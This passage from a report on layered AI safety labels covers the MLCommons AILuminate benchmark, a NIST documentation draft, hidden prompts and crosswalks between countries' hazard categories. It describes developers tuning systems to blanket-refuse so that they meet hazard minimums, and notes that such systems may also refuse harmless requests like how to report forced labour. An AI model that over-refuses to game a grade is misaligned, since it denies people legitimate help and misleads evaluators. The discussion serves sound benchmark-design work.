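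Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less comprehensive than those for customers or regulators, and internal records to be more thorough than public ones. The internal work can then support all the other documents. They also note that fuller documentation may save effort later, since staff can find information that would otherwise be spread across several teams. A benchmark publisher would save the most effort by generating every level of its report from the same records. Each audience would still need its own explanation, because one written for an engineer is unlikely to help a parent.

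The draft recommends one version for people and another for machines, with separate components that an organisation can shorten, expand or leave out. Documents that change after release should state when they were last updated. This matters more as the number of layers grows, because if a developer repairs a fault and the tester updates the leaf table but not the label, the two will contradict each other.

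The draft's largest gap for buyers is that it covers models without the filters and other components that companies add around them. NIST left these out because it considers documentation of whole systems less mature. A city that buys a chatbot gets the whole system, so its officials would need results for that system at every layer, or at least a clear warning that the tester had examined only the model.

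### Developers who tune for the headline grade

The most obvious objection to a label is that developers will try to improve their grade instead of safety. MLCommons' publicity rules strengthen this incentive, because the top-level grade is the only result a developer can print in an advertisement without a link. If that grade is an average, developers may find it easiest to raise it by improving in the less difficult categories and neglecting a rare but serious hazard.

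A label with a minimum for each hazard category reduces this incentive, because the developer gains nothing from improving other categories further until it fixes the weakest one. But the developer could still meet every minimum by making the system refuse more. Vidgen and colleagues' rules for version 0.5 forbid developers to study the topics within the hazard categories and tune a system to refuse questions about them. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban from the benchmark.

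Such a rule is hard to enforce, partly because MLCommons offers its practice test so that developers can tune their systems. A developer that uses failed practice prompts to stop its system from helping traffickers has improved the system, but if the system also stops explaining how to report forced labour, the developer has mainly improved its grade. Harmless prompts on the same subjects would reveal the difference, and a publisher could show the result beside the label. Hidden prompts would not, since blanket refusals work on them too. Version 0.5 did not measure false refusals because the working group lacked the resources to judge them.

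### Small leaf categories and hidden prompts

Many leaf categories may have too few prompts for their results to be published. A publisher could set a minimum, such as 300 prompts, and merge smaller leaf categories into their parent. In the invented test, every leaf category and the tag for children meet this minimum, but a combination such as "home addresses of children" has only 100 prompts. The publisher should report its three failures to the developer as a lead, without publishing a 3% failure rate. If a law makes such a small group important, the better solution is to write more prompts for it.

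Hidden prompts create a different problem because developers cannot see exactly what failed. MLCommons accepts this drawback. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new US government programme that also tests models on data their developers cannot see, starting with image analysis in areas such as genomics and public safety.

Practice prompts are a good guide to common faults but can easily miss a rare one that the official test happened to catch. With 1,000 practice prompts in a hazard category, a developer is almost certain to see a fault that affects one request in 100 (1 − 0.99^1,000 is more than 99.9%), but has only a 63% chance of seeing one that affects one request in 1,000.

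Publishers can also help by giving up some secrecy about the prompts. Vidgen and colleagues list several options, including hiding only a random part of the prompts or releasing them after a delay, such as six months. A delay would suit developers best if the publisher replaced the prompts at the same time, because developers could then study the old failures without learning the new test.

### Categories that do not match

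Layered reporting for several countries depends on crosswalks between their categories, which rarely match one to one. A publisher can at least record the type of match for each entry, because that determines what it can report.

| Relation to the reader's category | Example | What a publisher can report |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | AIR-Bench's hate speech about age, within NIST's broader risk of hateful content | Part of a combined rate |
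| Broader | AILuminate's sex-related crimes, compared with a law on one such crime | A warning sign, but no separate rate |
| Overlapping | AILuminate's violent crimes, compared with harm to children | A rate only after tagging the prompts |
| No match | Loss of control, which AILuminate does not test | "Not tested" |

Regional versions make this harder because a category can keep its name while its contents change. According to MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate*, researchers are adapting the 12 hazard categories to each region as well as translating them. This should make the tests more relevant locally, but the hate grades for India and the United States may then measure different things. MLCommons already forbids comparing AILuminate results across languages or versions.

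The verdict can also depend on the country. In one example from Parrish and colleagues, a user asks about packing an e-cigarette for a trip. Most countries allow this, but bringing one into Singapore is illegal, so advice that encourages it is unsafe there. Each record therefore needs a field for the country where the verdict applies.

Pluralis also separates safety from cultural appropriateness. In another of its examples, a system encourages someone to give a clock as a present. The advice is physically harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral. The annotators would mark the response as safe but inappropriate. Under a single violation rate, it would count either as a hazard, which exaggerates the danger, or as no problem at all.

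The publisher of an international label could test a common core with identical definitions everywhere and add a regional part with its own result. The core could include prompts about nerve gas or child sexual abuse, and the regional part could include prompts about local laws or religious customs. A multinational company could compare systems on the core and check the regional result for each country where it operates. The core would still need testing in each language, since a system that refuses a request in English may answer it in Tamil.
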